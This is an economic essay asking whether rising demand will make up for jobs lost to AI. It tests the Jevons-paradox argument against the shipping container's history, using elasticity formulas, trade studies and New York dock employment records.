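# Will rising demand make up for jobs lost to AI? A test against the history of the shipping container

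## The claim, and the arithmetic that decides it

A technology that raises output per worker has two opposing effects on employment. Fewer people can make the same amount, but each unit also costs less to make, and if producers lower their prices as a result, customers buy more. When the extra demand more than offsets the labour saved, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, a British economist who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines grew more efficient.

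Since 2025 the paradox has become a common answer to forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will put large numbers of people out of work. On this view, AI will make legal advice, software and medical scans so much cheaper that customers will want far more of them, and the people who supply them will keep their jobs. An offset is growth in demand large enough to replace the work that higher productivity removes. Nobody can yet observe the outcome for AI, but historians know what happened with the shipping container, a standard steel box that passes between ship, train and truck without anyone unpacking it. Cargo handling became many times more productive and world trade boomed, but most dock jobs still disappeared.

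### Advocates and sceptics

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, applied the argument to office work in December 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted on a blog. Levie predicted that most future AI use will be for work that nobody does today, such as contract reviews and software projects that would not otherwise have happened. That would mean more work but not necessarily more jobs, since AI might do nearly all of the extra work.

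Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, went further in *The Jevons Employment Effect From AI* (2026), arguing that as professional work gets cheaper, the number of firms and workers in law, accounting and consulting will grow. The chart of that growth is an illustration with no data in it. Slok did cite data on falling unemployment among young workers and record numbers of new businesses, but neither series isolates the effect of AI. A few weeks later, in *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer* (2026), Slok pointed to radiology, where the cost of PET, CT and MRI scans has fallen by 70 per cent, hospitals carry out many more of them, and radiologists' employment and pay have both risen.

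Radiology is the optimists' favourite example, partly because a famous forecast about it failed. Ten years ago the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products with federal clearance, and the profession has a persistent shortage of people. But an ageing population explains part of that shortage, so we can't tell from this case how much of the extra demand came from cheaper scans.

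The White House's Council of Economic Advisers makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). It sets three conditions for AI to raise employment: AI must make workers meaningfully more productive, the savings must lower prices, and lower prices must raise demand faster than AI cuts the labour needed for each unit. The Council allows for exceptions if AI works as independently as people do, or if it raises productivity dramatically without creating new demand for labour. Its examples of the paradox are mostly about coal, irrigation water, electric light and road space. Radiology is the only example that concerns a job, and there the Council wrote that something similar "may be occurring".

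Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spent much of 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his tone changed at a press briefing in May 2026. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, he said, people will do the other 10 per cent, and that part will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might disrupt the economy in ways they did not. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans responds that lawyers who need a tenth of the time might instead end up with less legal work, and their firms might employ fewer of them. Gans says the result depends on several things, including whether the freed hours make the remaining work better and whether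 a lower price brings in more clients.

OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) tries to sort more than 900 American occupations by these criteria. About 12 per cent of jobs could grow because of AI, as rising demand adds work. Another 24 per cent may see employment fall as their tasks change, although people stay necessary. A further 18 per cent face a higher short-term risk of automation, and 46 per cent will probably change less. The classification relies on guesses by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model about how far sales would rise in the two to three years after a 10 per cent price cut, which Richmond calls rough indicators. Richmond also concedes that AI could make some output so abundant that demand would fail to keep up.

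Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, raised a different kind of objection in a 2026 column for the technology site GeekWire. People can buy more only if they have the income. If the gains from AI go to the richest 0.1 per cent, demand may stall no matter how far prices fall, because a few billionaires cannot consume enough to keep an economy going.

### What the container changed

Until the 1950s nearly all general cargo travelled as breakbulk, in barrels, sacks and crates that dockworkers (longshoremen in the United States, dockers in Britain) loaded and unloaded piece by piece. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, remark that the method had hardly changed since the Phoenicians traded around the Mediterranean. Goods could be handled a dozen times between factory and customer, and a ship often spent two-thirds of its productive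 time in port.

Malcom McLean, a trucking entrepreneur from North Carolina, wanted to avoid congested highways by shipping truck cargo along the coast. On 26 April 1956 his converted wartime tanker, the Ideal X, left Port Newark for Houston with a reinforced deck that could carry 58 containers. The ship and its cranes had been designed for other work, and the larger savings came with purpose-built equipment. The first crane built for containers began operating in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the rate of an average gang of longshoremen.

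Agreement on sizes took longer. The first fully containerised ships carried 35-foot boxes, the longest that American highways allowed, while other companies preferred much smaller ones that forklifts could move. In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board chose standard boxes eight feet wide, eight feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long, and limited its construction subsidies to ships that fitted them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted those lengths in 1964, with a few smaller sizes that European countries favoured, and set rules for strength and lifting the next year. Container services between the United States and Europe began in 1966. By 1983 containers were moving through the ports or railways of 122 of the 157 countries that Bernhofen and colleagues studied.

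The consultancy McKinsey measured what this did to dock labour in Britain and Europe. An hour of dock labour moved 1.7 tons in 1965 and 30 tons at purpose-built container terminals in 1970–71, a productivity multiplier of 17.6. A port that still handled some cargo the old way would have had a lower average, but containers soon replaced most of the old handling. In Britain, their share of the trade that suited them rose from about 20 per cent in 1967 to about 80 per cent by 1973. McKinsey's figures cover only the dock and leave out the hours people spent packing and emptying boxes elsewhere.

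### Demand divided by productivity

Hours of labour equal the quantity produced divided by output per hour. It follows that

labour after ÷ labour before = demand multiplier ÷ productivity multiplier

where the demand multiplier is the quantity that customers buy after the new technology divided by the quantity they bought before it. This is bookkeeping, and it holds whatever caused demand to grow. With McKinsey's figures, tonnage had to rise 17.6 times to keep the hours of dock work constant. A port that handled five times its old tonnage would have needed only 28 per cent of the old hours.

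Forecasting employment requires knowing how customers respond to price. The usual measure is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019), which examines how demand shaped earlier waves of automation, starts from the case most favourable to the optimists, in which labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass every saving on to customers. The price then equals the hourly wage divided by output per hour.

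Suppose productivity rises by a factor g and the wage stays the same. The price falls to 1/g of its old level. If the elasticity is a constant, e, customers buy g^e times as much. Each unit needs only 1/g as much labour, so

labour after ÷ labour before = g^e ÷ g = g^(e − 1)

Employment rises if e is above one and falls if it is below one. At one, the extra sales and the saved labour cancel out, and employment does not change however large g is. With the docks' g of 17.6, an elasticity of 0.5 would leave 24 per cent of the work, and an elasticity of 1.5 would more than quadruple it.

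Bessen concluded from this, against common opinion, that faster technical progress creates jobs faster where demand is elastic enough. Amodei's worry about speed still stands, because the formula compares only the situation before and after the change. It leaves out how long customers take to find new uses for a cheaper service, and what workers live on in the meantime. It also assumes that the savings reach the customer. If a firm cuts its costs but keeps its price the same, it sells no more than before, and its labour falls to 1/g of the earlier level.

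### Why a small share of the price matters

Importers pay for dock labour only because their goods have to cross a quay. Economists call this derived demand. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) applied the idea to AI with the example of a restaurant, which hires waiters only because it needs orders taken and mistakes put right. When a machine makes such work cheaper, firms use less labour for each unit of output (the substitution effect), but the product also gets cheaper and sells more (the scale effect). Employment rises only if the scale effect is larger.

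The scale effect is weak when the cost of the work is a small part of the final price. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of corn, which costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm gate, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. If farmers gave the corn away, the bag would still cost around $3.90. People wouldn't eat many more corn chips because a bag was 10 cents cheaper, so a further leap in farm productivity would do very little to keep farm workers employed.

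Let s be the share of the final price that pays for the work. When productivity rises by a factor g and every saving reaches the customer, the price changes by

price after ÷ price before = 1 − s + s/g

When productivity rises by one per cent, labour per unit falls by one per cent, the price falls by roughly s per cent and sales rise by s × e per cent, where s is the work's share of the price and e is the elasticity of demand. Employment therefore holds steady when e is 1/s, which is one if the work accounts for the whole price and ten if it accounts for a tenth. Larger gains are harder to offset, because each successive gain takes less off the price than the one before, and the price cannot fall below 1 − s of its old level.

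Dock work fits this pattern. In 1964 a researcher named Eyre broke down the pre-container cost of sending one truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy in France. Bernhofen and colleagues give the shares as 48.7 per cent for port costs, 24.4 per cent for the ocean crossing, 14.3 per cent for freight to the American port, 8.6 per cent for inland freight in Europe and 4 per cent for local freight near the ports. If the container had eliminated port costs, the freight bill would have fallen to 51.3 per cent of its old level. For shipments to rise to 17.6 times their old level in response, the elasticity of shipments to the freight bill would have had to be ln 17.6 ÷ −ln 0.513, or about 4.3.

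Customers respond to the price of the goods, though, and freight is only part of that. If, purely for illustration, freight was 10 per cent of the price, removing the port costs would have cut the price by 4.87 per cent. Buyers would have had to respond by importing 17.6 times as much, which implies an elasticity of shipments to the price of the goods of about 57.

One truckload of medicine cannot represent all cargo. The calculation also favours the optimists in one way, because port costs included more than dockworkers' wages and container terminals cost money to build and run. It works against them in another, because it leaves out the savings from faster and safer shipping. The journey between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34, insurance on imports fell from £0.24 to £0.04 a ton, and the cost of capital tied up in goods in transit between Hamburg and Sydney fell from about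 £2 to £1 a ton. For average cargo worth about £60 a ton, the savings on insurance and capital equal another 2 per cent of its value. Adding them to the eliminated port costs lowers the required elasticity from 57 to about 40.

Shipments can be more elastic than consumption, because a small fall in the landed price may lead a shop or factory to switch from a domestic supplier to a foreign one. But an elasticity of forty is still very high. Tonnage could also grow for reasons unrelated to the container, such as rising incomes and lower tariffs, and all of that growth counts towards the 17.6. The real value of world trade, across all modes of transport, rose about sevenfold between the early 1960s and 1990.

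### Cloth, steel and cars

Rising demand has made up for lost jobs before, sometimes by a wide margin. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. By the formula above, and leaving foreign trade aside, that meant more than three times as much labour. Bessen found that employment also rose in steel after American mills adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and in cars after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913. In all three industries, employment grew for decades while productivity grew fast, then fell while productivity kept growing. American producers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and in primary steel the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

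Bessen's explanation is that demand became less elastic as prices dropped:

| Industry | Price elasticity, early | Price elasticity, late |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The model behind these estimates assumes that a household has many possible uses for cloth, each worth a different amount to it, and buys enough for every use that is worth more than the price. A first set of clothes, for example, is worth more than curtains. A price cut raises demand a lot when cloth is expensive and most uses are unmet, but much less when cloth is cheap and people already have nearly all they want. If the uses are spread evenly between zero and some top value b, the elasticity at a price p is p/(b − p), which is 9 when the price is nine-tenths of b, 1 at half of b, and 0.11 at a tenth of b. Employment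 therefore rises as the price falls to half of b, then declines as the price falls further. Bessen proved that several other common distributions also put elasticity above one at high prices and below one at low prices.

Bessen estimated the elasticities using a lognormal distribution, in which a few uses are worth far more than the rest, and it tracked consumption of all three goods closely. Falling prices probably explain more of the growth in consumption than rising incomes do, because American output per head grew thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011 while output per hour in cotton textiles grew more than eight hundredfold. The model leaves out close substitutes and the business cycle, and foreign competition pushed employment below its predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. Bessen called the elasticities very rough, but they would have to be wrong by a wide margin to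 move the late figures above one.

The highest of these elasticities was 6.77, for cars in 1910. An elasticity of 4.3 to the freight bill would have been exceptional but within the range that new industries have reached, while one of 40 or 57 to the price of the goods would have been far outside it. Textile jobs disappeared because customers eventually had enough cloth. Dock jobs faced a further obstacle, because even when customers wanted many more foreign goods, only a small part of the price went to the docks.

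The model also stops working where machines take over a job entirely, because demand cannot create work for people who are no longer part of production. Bessen thought this was rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only the elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Bessen expected partial automation to remain the norm with AI for ten or twenty years, because AI still failed badly at many human tasks. That was reasonable at the end of the 2010s, but AI systems can now do far more of the tasks in an office job, so the forecast is less reliable.

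### Five measures of an offset

Much of the disagreement about Jevons comes from people counting different things. An offset for the job means at least as many hours remain of the particular work, such as loading ships, translating documents or answering customers' calls. The formula g^(e − 1) predicts the change in those hours.

Total employment in an industry can hold steady while one job within it disappears. A port that needs fewer people on the quay may need more crane drivers, truckers and clerks. Slok's forecast for law and consulting covers everyone who works in those fields, whatever their job.

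Growth may also occur in a different place from the job losses. The container terminals at Newark and Oakland took business from New York and San Francisco, so a national total for port work would not show what happened in either city. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, distinguished between the economy and individual places when he appeared with Amodei at the May 2026 briefing. He said that capitalism is good at recreating jobs and that life gets better, though not always for a town that loses its factory.

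Another measure is what the people who held the jobs when the technology came did next, and what they earned. New jobs in the same town may go to others. Lichtenberg observed that cheaper legal services could enrich the partners of large law firms while first-year associates lose the document review that used to employ them. Bessen expected retraining and moving to be highly disruptive even if total employment stayed high.

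Across the whole economy, the demand that offsets job losses can come from products other than the one that got cheaper. People who save money on one thing spend it on another, which may take more labour to produce. Albrecht traced this through American history. In 1929 most consumer spending went on goods, while today about two-thirds goes on services, which pay more of their revenue to workers. The economist Philip Trammell doubts that the pattern will last, because AI can keep inventing new products that compete with human services for the same money. Albrecht replied by calculating a minimum share for workers. If AI took over 85 per cent of the economy, and the remaining 15 per cent of spending went on things with at least 30 per cent human labour in them, workers would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of all spending, compared with about two-thirds of American national income today.

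## World trade: how much more cargo the container brought

Cargo would have had to grow 17.6-fold to keep dock hours at the new terminals steady. World trade grew about sevenfold, and the container caused only part of that growth. Marc Levinson, who wrote the history *The Box* (2006), thought it impossible to quantify how much the container mattered to the world economy, but Bernhofen and colleagues tried to estimate it.

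### Adoption dates and German engineers

Bernhofen and colleagues began with records of trade between 157 countries from 1962 to 1990, divided into about 500 product groups. They then searched back volumes of the trade journal *Containerisation International* for the year in which each country first handled containers at a port or a railway terminal. They included railways because landlocked countries could adopt containers by rail, as Austria and Switzerland did in 1968 through the ports of Rotterdam and Hamburg. A container journey needs equipment at both ends, so they treated two countries as a container pair only once both had adopted containers.

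Their equation, in simplified form, is

growth of trade = a × C + b × C × P + controls

Growth is the change in the natural logarithm of the value of trade in one product between two countries, over a step of about five years. C is 1 in the step when the two countries became a container pair, and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if the product fits in a container and 0 if not, according to a 1968 list by a society of German engineers. The controls account for free-trade agreements and for membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. They also account for anything that affected all of a country's trade, or all trade in a product, at a given time, such as a recession or a rise in the price of steel. The full equation adds terms for the next two steps, because gains could take up to 15 years to appear.

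The number a measures how much faster trade grew between countries that had both adopted containers than between countries that had not yet done so. The number b measures how much faster still trade between the adopting countries grew in goods that fit in a container.

### Thirteen times as much trade, or 17 per cent more

For the 22 rich countries in the sample, a was 0.987 in the step when a pair adopted containers, 0.842 in the next and 0.766 in the one after. These add up to 2.595, and e^2.595 is 13.4. By the timing comparison, rich countries traded 13.4 times as much with each other after 15 years as they would have without containers, an increase of about 1,240 per cent. For all 157 countries, the same comparison gives ten times as much trade, or 900 per cent more. By the same method, a free-trade agreement raised trade by 68 per cent and shared GATT membership raised it by 194 per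 cent.

The product comparison gave much smaller numbers. Between rich countries, trade in goods that fit in a container grew 17.4 per cent more in the first five years than trade in other goods, with no significant gain after that. Across all countries the difference was 14.1 per cent, and it appeared only after the first five years.

Bernhofen and colleagues trust the smaller numbers more as evidence of cause and effect. Countries chose when to build container terminals, and a government that saw its trade growing fast had more reason to build one. In that case trade growth would have led to container adoption, and a would be too high. To check for this, they looked at the step before adoption. Across all 157 countries, pairs that were about to adopt containers were already increasing their trade faster than other pairs, by about 35 per cent over five years. Between rich countries, the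 main version of the equation showed no such difference, but in two alternative versions trade had grown more slowly before adoption, so whether the rich-country estimates pass this check depends on the version used.

Comparing goods that fit in a container with goods that do not reduces this problem. An outside event that led two countries both to trade more and to adopt containers would usually raise trade in both kinds of goods, and the comparison would cancel it out. Only an event that favoured goods that fit could bias the result. In the main version of the comparison, trade in those goods was growing no faster than trade in other goods before adoption.

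Most experts of the 1960s regarded the container as a niche technology, so few governments can have adopted it because they foresaw a trade boom. This supports the timing comparison. But the rich-country figure relies on small differences in adoption dates. Only West Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States had containers by 1967, and every other rich country except Iceland had them by 1972. Because the equation uses data at five-year intervals, the estimate depends heavily on the six pairs among those first four countries, which had containers one interval earlier than nearly all the other pairs.

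The 13.4 multiplier is also odd, because it comes from a, the effect on goods with P equal to 0. These are goods that could not travel in a container, such as assembled cars and heavy machinery. For goods that could, the product effect raises the multiplier to about 15.7. Containers may have helped other cargo too, because ports and railways modernised for everything at once. In a 2013 draft, Bernhofen and colleagues suggested that cheaper shipping of car parts increased trade in finished cars. Or the adoption dates may coincide with something else that raised trade in all goods. The draft put the rich-country gain at about 700 per cent over 20 years and called it causal. The later version nearly doubled the figure but made the causal claim with much less confidence.

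The product comparison may instead understate the effect, because it leaves out any gain that containers brought to every kind of cargo. The engineers' list also misjudged some goods, such as fresh food, which could later be shipped in refrigerated containers. When Bernhofen and colleagues removed from the comparison group the goods that Americans were shipping largely in containers by 2003, the estimated gain in trade between rich countries rose to 85 per cent over ten years. In that version, though, trade in goods suited to containers seems to have been growing faster even before countries adopted them. The container's true effect on trade between rich countries therefore lies somewhere between less than a fifth more trade and more than ten times as much.

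### Dividing by 17.6

Dividing each estimate by the terminals' productivity multiplier gives the share of dock hours that would have survived:

| Estimate of the container's effect on trade | Demand multiplier | Dock hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries, timing, after 5 years | 2.7 | 15% |
| Rich countries, timing, after 15 years | 13.4 | 76% |
| All countries, timing, after 15 years | 10.0 | 57% |
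| Rich countries, product comparison | 1.17 | 7% |
| All countries, product comparison | 1.14 | 6% |

Even the highest of these, with the extra 17 per cent for goods that fit in a box, is too small to make up for the lost dock work. The growth also came late. The terminals made their productivity gain in about five years, by which point trade between the adopting countries was 2.7 times higher. Another ten years of growth would have been little help to a docker who lost a job in 1971.

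One version of the equation does give a multiplier large enough to make up for the lost hours. When Bernhofen and colleagues allowed each pair of countries its own long-run rate of growth, the 15-year multiplier for rich countries rose to about 23. It is hard to believe that the container raised total trade that much, since world trade grew only sevenfold from all causes together, which would have left about 40 per cent of the hours. The estimates compare pairs of countries that both had containers with other pairs, so if an importer switched from a supplier in a country without containers to one in a country with them, the multiplier would rise even though total world trade stayed the same. The estimates also give small trade flows the same weight as large ones.

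All of these figures measure the value of trade, not the tonnage that dockworkers handled. A ton of radios is worth far more than a ton of steel bars and takes no more work to lift off a ship. Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn’t Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, points out that the Kennedy Round, a set of GATT tariff cuts that took effect between 1967 and 1972, reduced American tariffs most on manufactured goods, which tend to be worth a lot per ton. If trade in those goods grew fastest, tonnage rose by less than the table implies.

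The benchmark of 17.6 is strict in one respect, because productivity rose more slowly across whole ports than at the new terminals. Bridgman's data imply that tons per hour rose about 6.8 times in the Port of New York and New Jersey between 1960 and 1988, and about 11 times on the US Pacific coast. A thirteenfold rise in tonnage would have kept dockers in both places fully employed, while a rise of 17 per cent would have made almost no difference.

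### Did shipping get cheaper?

Bernhofen and colleagues measured trade directly, so they did not need to show that freight had become cheaper. The Jevons argument does depend on a fall in price, and several economists who looked for one had trouble finding it.

In a 2007 survey, David Hummels found that ocean shipping rates rose between 1974 and 1984, after the United States had adopted containers. Containers saved money, but the oil price rises of the 1970s increased fuel costs enough to cancel the saving. In *The growth of world trade*, Baier and Bergstrand (2001) compared the causes of trade growth among rich countries between the late 1950s and the late 1980s, and concluded that falling tariffs mattered more than three times as much as falling transport costs. Bernhofen and colleagues objected that some of the transport figures behind this result look wrong. The figures show Austria's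 transport costs rising between 1958 and 1986, although Austria had rail links to the main container ports from 1968. The model also covers only finished goods, so it leaves out the trade in parts, which grew as companies spread production across countries.

Official American figures on import freight begin in 1974, when containers already carried more than 70 per cent of general cargo on the Pacific coast. Bridgman recovered earlier results from the Census Bureau and the Tariff Commission, which had sampled freight and insurance costs from 1965 to 1973. These costs fell from 10 per cent of the value of imports to 6.7 per cent, but most of the fall came in 1965–66, before containers had spread on international routes. The figure stayed flat while containers were taking over. Between 1966 and 1970 the largest drops were in wood and petroleum, and tankers carried most of the petroleum. Freight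 costs barely changed for clothing and other consumer goods, which did travel in containers.

Trade in those consumer goods grew anyway, and Bridgman attributes the growth to the Kennedy Round. This is a problem for the product comparison, because a tariff cut aimed at manufactured goods would favour goods that fit in a container. The controls that Bernhofen and colleagues used would absorb a cut that applied to a product everywhere, but they would miss part of a cut that applied only among the countries that were adopting containers at the time. So tariff cuts may explain part of even the 17.4 per cent.

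Why did freight not get cheaper when dock labour had become so much more productive? In the Port of New York and New Jersey, tons per hour rose 136 per cent between 1966 and 1975, enough to cut the labour cost of a ton by 58 per cent if the whole saving had reached customers. Bridgman found that it fell by 14 per cent after allowing for inflation. Ports had few competitors and the dockers' unions were strong, so workers kept much of the gain as benefits and guaranteed pay. New cranes, ships and terminals were expensive as well. The saving did reach customers later, as the dockers who held those guarantees retired. Bridgman's figures for the United States show the change:

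| | 1967–73 | 1973–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in tariffs, percentage points | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Fall in freight costs, percentage points | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Growth in exports relative to goods output | 33.8% | 33.3% |

On this evidence the container did help trade to expand, but about a decade after it arrived.

Coşar and Demir (2018), in *Shipping inside the Box*, avoided the problem of old freight data by studying exporters who still choose between containers and breakbulk. In 2013 containers carried only 41 per cent of Turkey's seaborne exports of general cargo by weight, and 46 per cent of America's. Using customs records from 27,241 Turkish exporters, Coşar and Demir compared the sales of different products that the same firm sent to the same country, some in containers and some as breakbulk, and inferred the difference in shipping cost from those sales. A container costs about 27 per cent more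 than breakbulk at the start of a journey, but its cost rises more slowly with distance. At 10,400 kilometres, the median distance between two countries, it saves 16 to 22 per cent. In American import records, freight and insurance per kilogram were also typically about 20 per cent lower for goods in containers.

They estimated that without containers total seaborne exports would have been 14 per cent lower for Turkey and 21 per cent lower for the United States. By that estimate, containers raised exports by 16 and 27 per cent, close to the results of the product comparison, which used a quite different method and period. However, the estimate compares containers with the breakbulk shipping of 2013, and the saving over the docks of 1955 may have been larger.

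Saving the dockers' hours would have taken an elasticity of 4.3 with respect to the freight bill, or about 40 with respect to the price of the goods. Coşar and Demir estimate the response to shipping costs at 2.3 to 3. Bridgman's model matches the growth of American exports if they rise by about 7 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in the cost of the goods, including tariff and freight. Both responses are strong by the standards of most markets, but neither would have saved the dockers' hours.

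### Time, theft and strikes

A freight rate covers the voyage from port to port, but importers also care how long the goods take and how many arrive. Dockers in New York used to joke that their wages were "twenty dollars a day and all the Scotch you could carry home", and sealed steel boxes made such theft much harder. Containers also ended the frequent delays from dock strikes, according to Bernhofen and colleagues. *All aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the average ship's stay at one unnamed port fell from eight days to 11 hours.

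Hummels suspected that these improvements in quality were the container's main benefit and that price indices missed them. A shop that receives its stock a month sooner, with nothing missing, has in effect paid less for it even if the shipping line charges the same. This could explain how the container increased trade while freight rates stayed flat, but it doesn't support the thirteenfold estimate. On the Europe–Australia route, the savings on insurance and on capital tied up in transit came to about 2 per cent of the value of average cargo, and nothing in the studies above suggests that buyers multiply their orders in response to savings of that size.

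### The world economy without containers

To estimate what the container was worth to the whole world, Ducruet and colleagues built a model of 2,636 cities, 553 of them with ports, in which goods travel between cities over land and sea. Landowners in a port city decide how much land to give to the port. A bigger port handles cargo more cheaply, but it leaves less land for other uses and its traffic makes the city less pleasant to live in. The economists chose each city's productivity, attractiveness and port costs so that the model reproduced the actual populations, incomes and shipping of 1990. Then they reset port costs to what they would have been without containers, removed the advantage that containers had given to deep harbours, and solved the model again.

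Without containers, world trade would have been an estimated 4.17 percentage points lower as a share of world output. That share actually rose by 15 points between 1960 and 1990, so the container accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase. Containers made people 3.4 per cent better off, on a measure that combines what they can buy with how pleasant their city is. The land that ports took up reduced this gain by about 8 per cent, but specialisation, with some cities concentrating on port work and others leaving it, offset nearly half of that reduction.

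The size of the result depends on Ducruet and colleagues' assumption that containers had cut the cost of moving goods through ports by 25 per cent by 1990. They started from a textbook estimate that maritime transport costs fell by at least 70 per cent by 2010. They then assumed that savings grew in step with the size of ships, which put 36 per cent of the reduction before 1990. Their main model also leaves out any saving on inland transport.

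The model has a more basic limit on the question of jobs. It assumes that wages adjust until every worker has a job, so displaced dockers always move into other work. In the main version, ports use land but no labour, although adding dock labour made little difference to the predictions. A gain of 3.4 per cent across the world's population is very large in total, but it could still come with heavy losses for the few who used to carry the cargo and no growth in the port cities, where Ducruet and colleagues found that extra shipping did not bring extra people.

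### The boom that forecasters missed

Whatever the container's exact share, trade after 1966 grew far more than people who studied the new technology had expected. Levinson wrote that nobody foresaw it. Through the 1960s, one study after another assumed that existing trends in imports and exports would continue and estimated how quickly cargo would move from breakbulk into containers. The forecasters treated the container as a cheaper way to carry goods that people already shipped, and did not ask which goods people would start to ship once shipping was cheap and reliable.

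Benjamin Chinitz, a Harvard economist who studied freight in the New York region in the late 1950s, predicted that containers would help New York's manufacturers by letting them supply the American South more cheaply than plants in New England or the Midwest could. He expected no effect on clothing, the region's largest manufacturing industry, because transport costs mattered little to it. He overlooked that distant factories would also be able to reach New York's customers. Cheap shipping made it practical to bring almost anything from far away, and much of American manufacturing suffered.

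A forecast of demand for AI's output can repeat the mistake of the 1960s studies if it counts the contracts lawyers review today, or the programs companies commission, and estimates what share of them AI will take over. That method omits work that nobody pays for now, where Levie expects most AI use to go. A short horizon also leaves out demand. By the timing comparison, trade between rich countries rose 2.7 times in the first five years after adoption and another five times in the next ten. OpenAI's sorting of occupations uses guesses about sales two to three years after a price cut. A similar exercise for shipping in 1966 would have missed most of the growth, as well as customers who cared more about speed and theft than about the freight rate.

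But a better forecast of trade would not have changed the outlook for dockworkers much. The studies of the 1960s badly underestimated demand, yet dock hours at the new terminals still fell, because output per hour grew faster than cargo did, even on a generous estimate. For AI, the productivity multiplier is as uncertain as the demand multiplier. Chinitz's error also raises the question of who will get the new business, which neither multiplier measures. A law firm that expects cheaper legal work to bring in more clients should also ask whether those clients could now do the work themselves or send it to a firm on another continent.

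## New York: the port grew and the city's docks closed

The port of New York lies in two states, with Manhattan, Brooklyn and Staten Island in New York, and Newark, Elizabeth and the Jersey City waterfront in New Jersey. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report, 1962-1963* records 4.5 million hirings of dockworkers, each for a day's work, in the year to June 1962, 79 per cent of them on the New York side. The Commission's *Annual Report 1995-1996* records only 672,000 days of work in the year to June 1996, 83 per cent of them in New Jersey. The harbour stayed busy, handling the equivalent of 2.3 million twenty-foot containers in 1995, and 8.9 million in 2025 according to Lauriat (2026), in *The Port of New York/New Jersey building for the future*.

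### How the cargo crossed the harbour

A container terminal needs open ground beside the berth for cranes and for containers waiting to be loaded onto ships or trucks. The city's piers backed on to crowded streets and were already struggling to handle trucks before containers arrived. In the early 1960s, the Commission reported, drivers often joined the queue very early in the morning and waited all day, and some paid dock employees to let them in first. *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (Levinson, 2006) cites a 1963 estimate by the city's own port council that a ton of general cargo cost $10 to handle in New York and $5 in Baltimore.

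The Port of New York Authority, an agency of New York and New Jersey, had money to spend on docks, but the city did not want its help. In 1946 the city's commissioner of marine and aviation rejected calls for the Authority to improve the harbour, saying, "The Port Authority has nothing to do with the Port of New York." Two years later the Authority proposed to develop the city's piers, and the city turned it down.

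The Authority ran some piers in Brooklyn but also built in New Jersey. By March 1954 it had nearly finished a $6 million terminal at Port Newark. In 1949 it had thought the neighbouring waterfront at Elizabeth best suited to industry. But by 1956 it was taking land there for a port, and Elizabeth's officials protested that this broke a promise made in 1951. McLean's first container ship left Port Newark in April 1956, and container service across the Atlantic began ten years later.

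In 1956 city officials published a plan to rebuild the waterfront, and the planning commission was still drafting proposals in 1964. But Robert Moses, who built much of the city's highway network, appears to have had no interest in shipping. In December 1973 the Waterfront Commission merged its Manhattan hiring centres into one, according to its *Annual Report 1973-1974*.

Because the Commission ran the hiring centres, its records show where the work was. This table gives days of work, in thousands, for years ending in June:

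| Year | Manhattan | Brooklyn and Staten Island | Newark and Elizabeth | Jersey City, Hoboken and nearby | Whole port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–62 | 1,408 | 2,192 | 393 | 550 | 4,544 |
| 1963–64 | 1,423 | 2,310 | 513 | 459 | 4,705 |
| 1973–74 | 212 | 1,306 | 860 | 320 | 2,698 |
| 1979–80 | 97 | 808 | 787 | 232 | 1,925 |
| 1995–96 | 20 | 95 | 473 | 84 | 672 |

Brooklyn's docks were still gaining work just before the Atlantic container service began. Ten years later Manhattan had lost 85 per cent of its dock work, and Brooklyn and Staten Island had lost 43 per cent. The cargo moved across the harbour to New Jersey, but little of the work went with it. The New York side lost 2.2 million days of work a year, and New Jersey gained 208,000, less than a tenth as many.

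### Names on a list

New York and New Jersey created the Commission in 1953 to drive racketeers off the docks. Dockworkers and the checkers who tallied the cargo had to join its register to work there. The next table compares the size of that register with the hours reported by the New York Shipping Association, the employers' group. Hours and cargo are for the same year as the register or the year before, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

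| June | Dockworkers and checkers on the register | Hours worked, millions | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 31,639 | 37.8 | – |
| 1962 | 26,174 | 42.0 | 13.9 million tons of foreign general cargo |
| 1974 | 14,547 | 24.4 | – |
| 1980 | 10,692 | 18.2 | 16.3 million tons of foreign general cargo |
| 1996 | 3,440 | 7.1 | 2.3 million twenty-foot containers |

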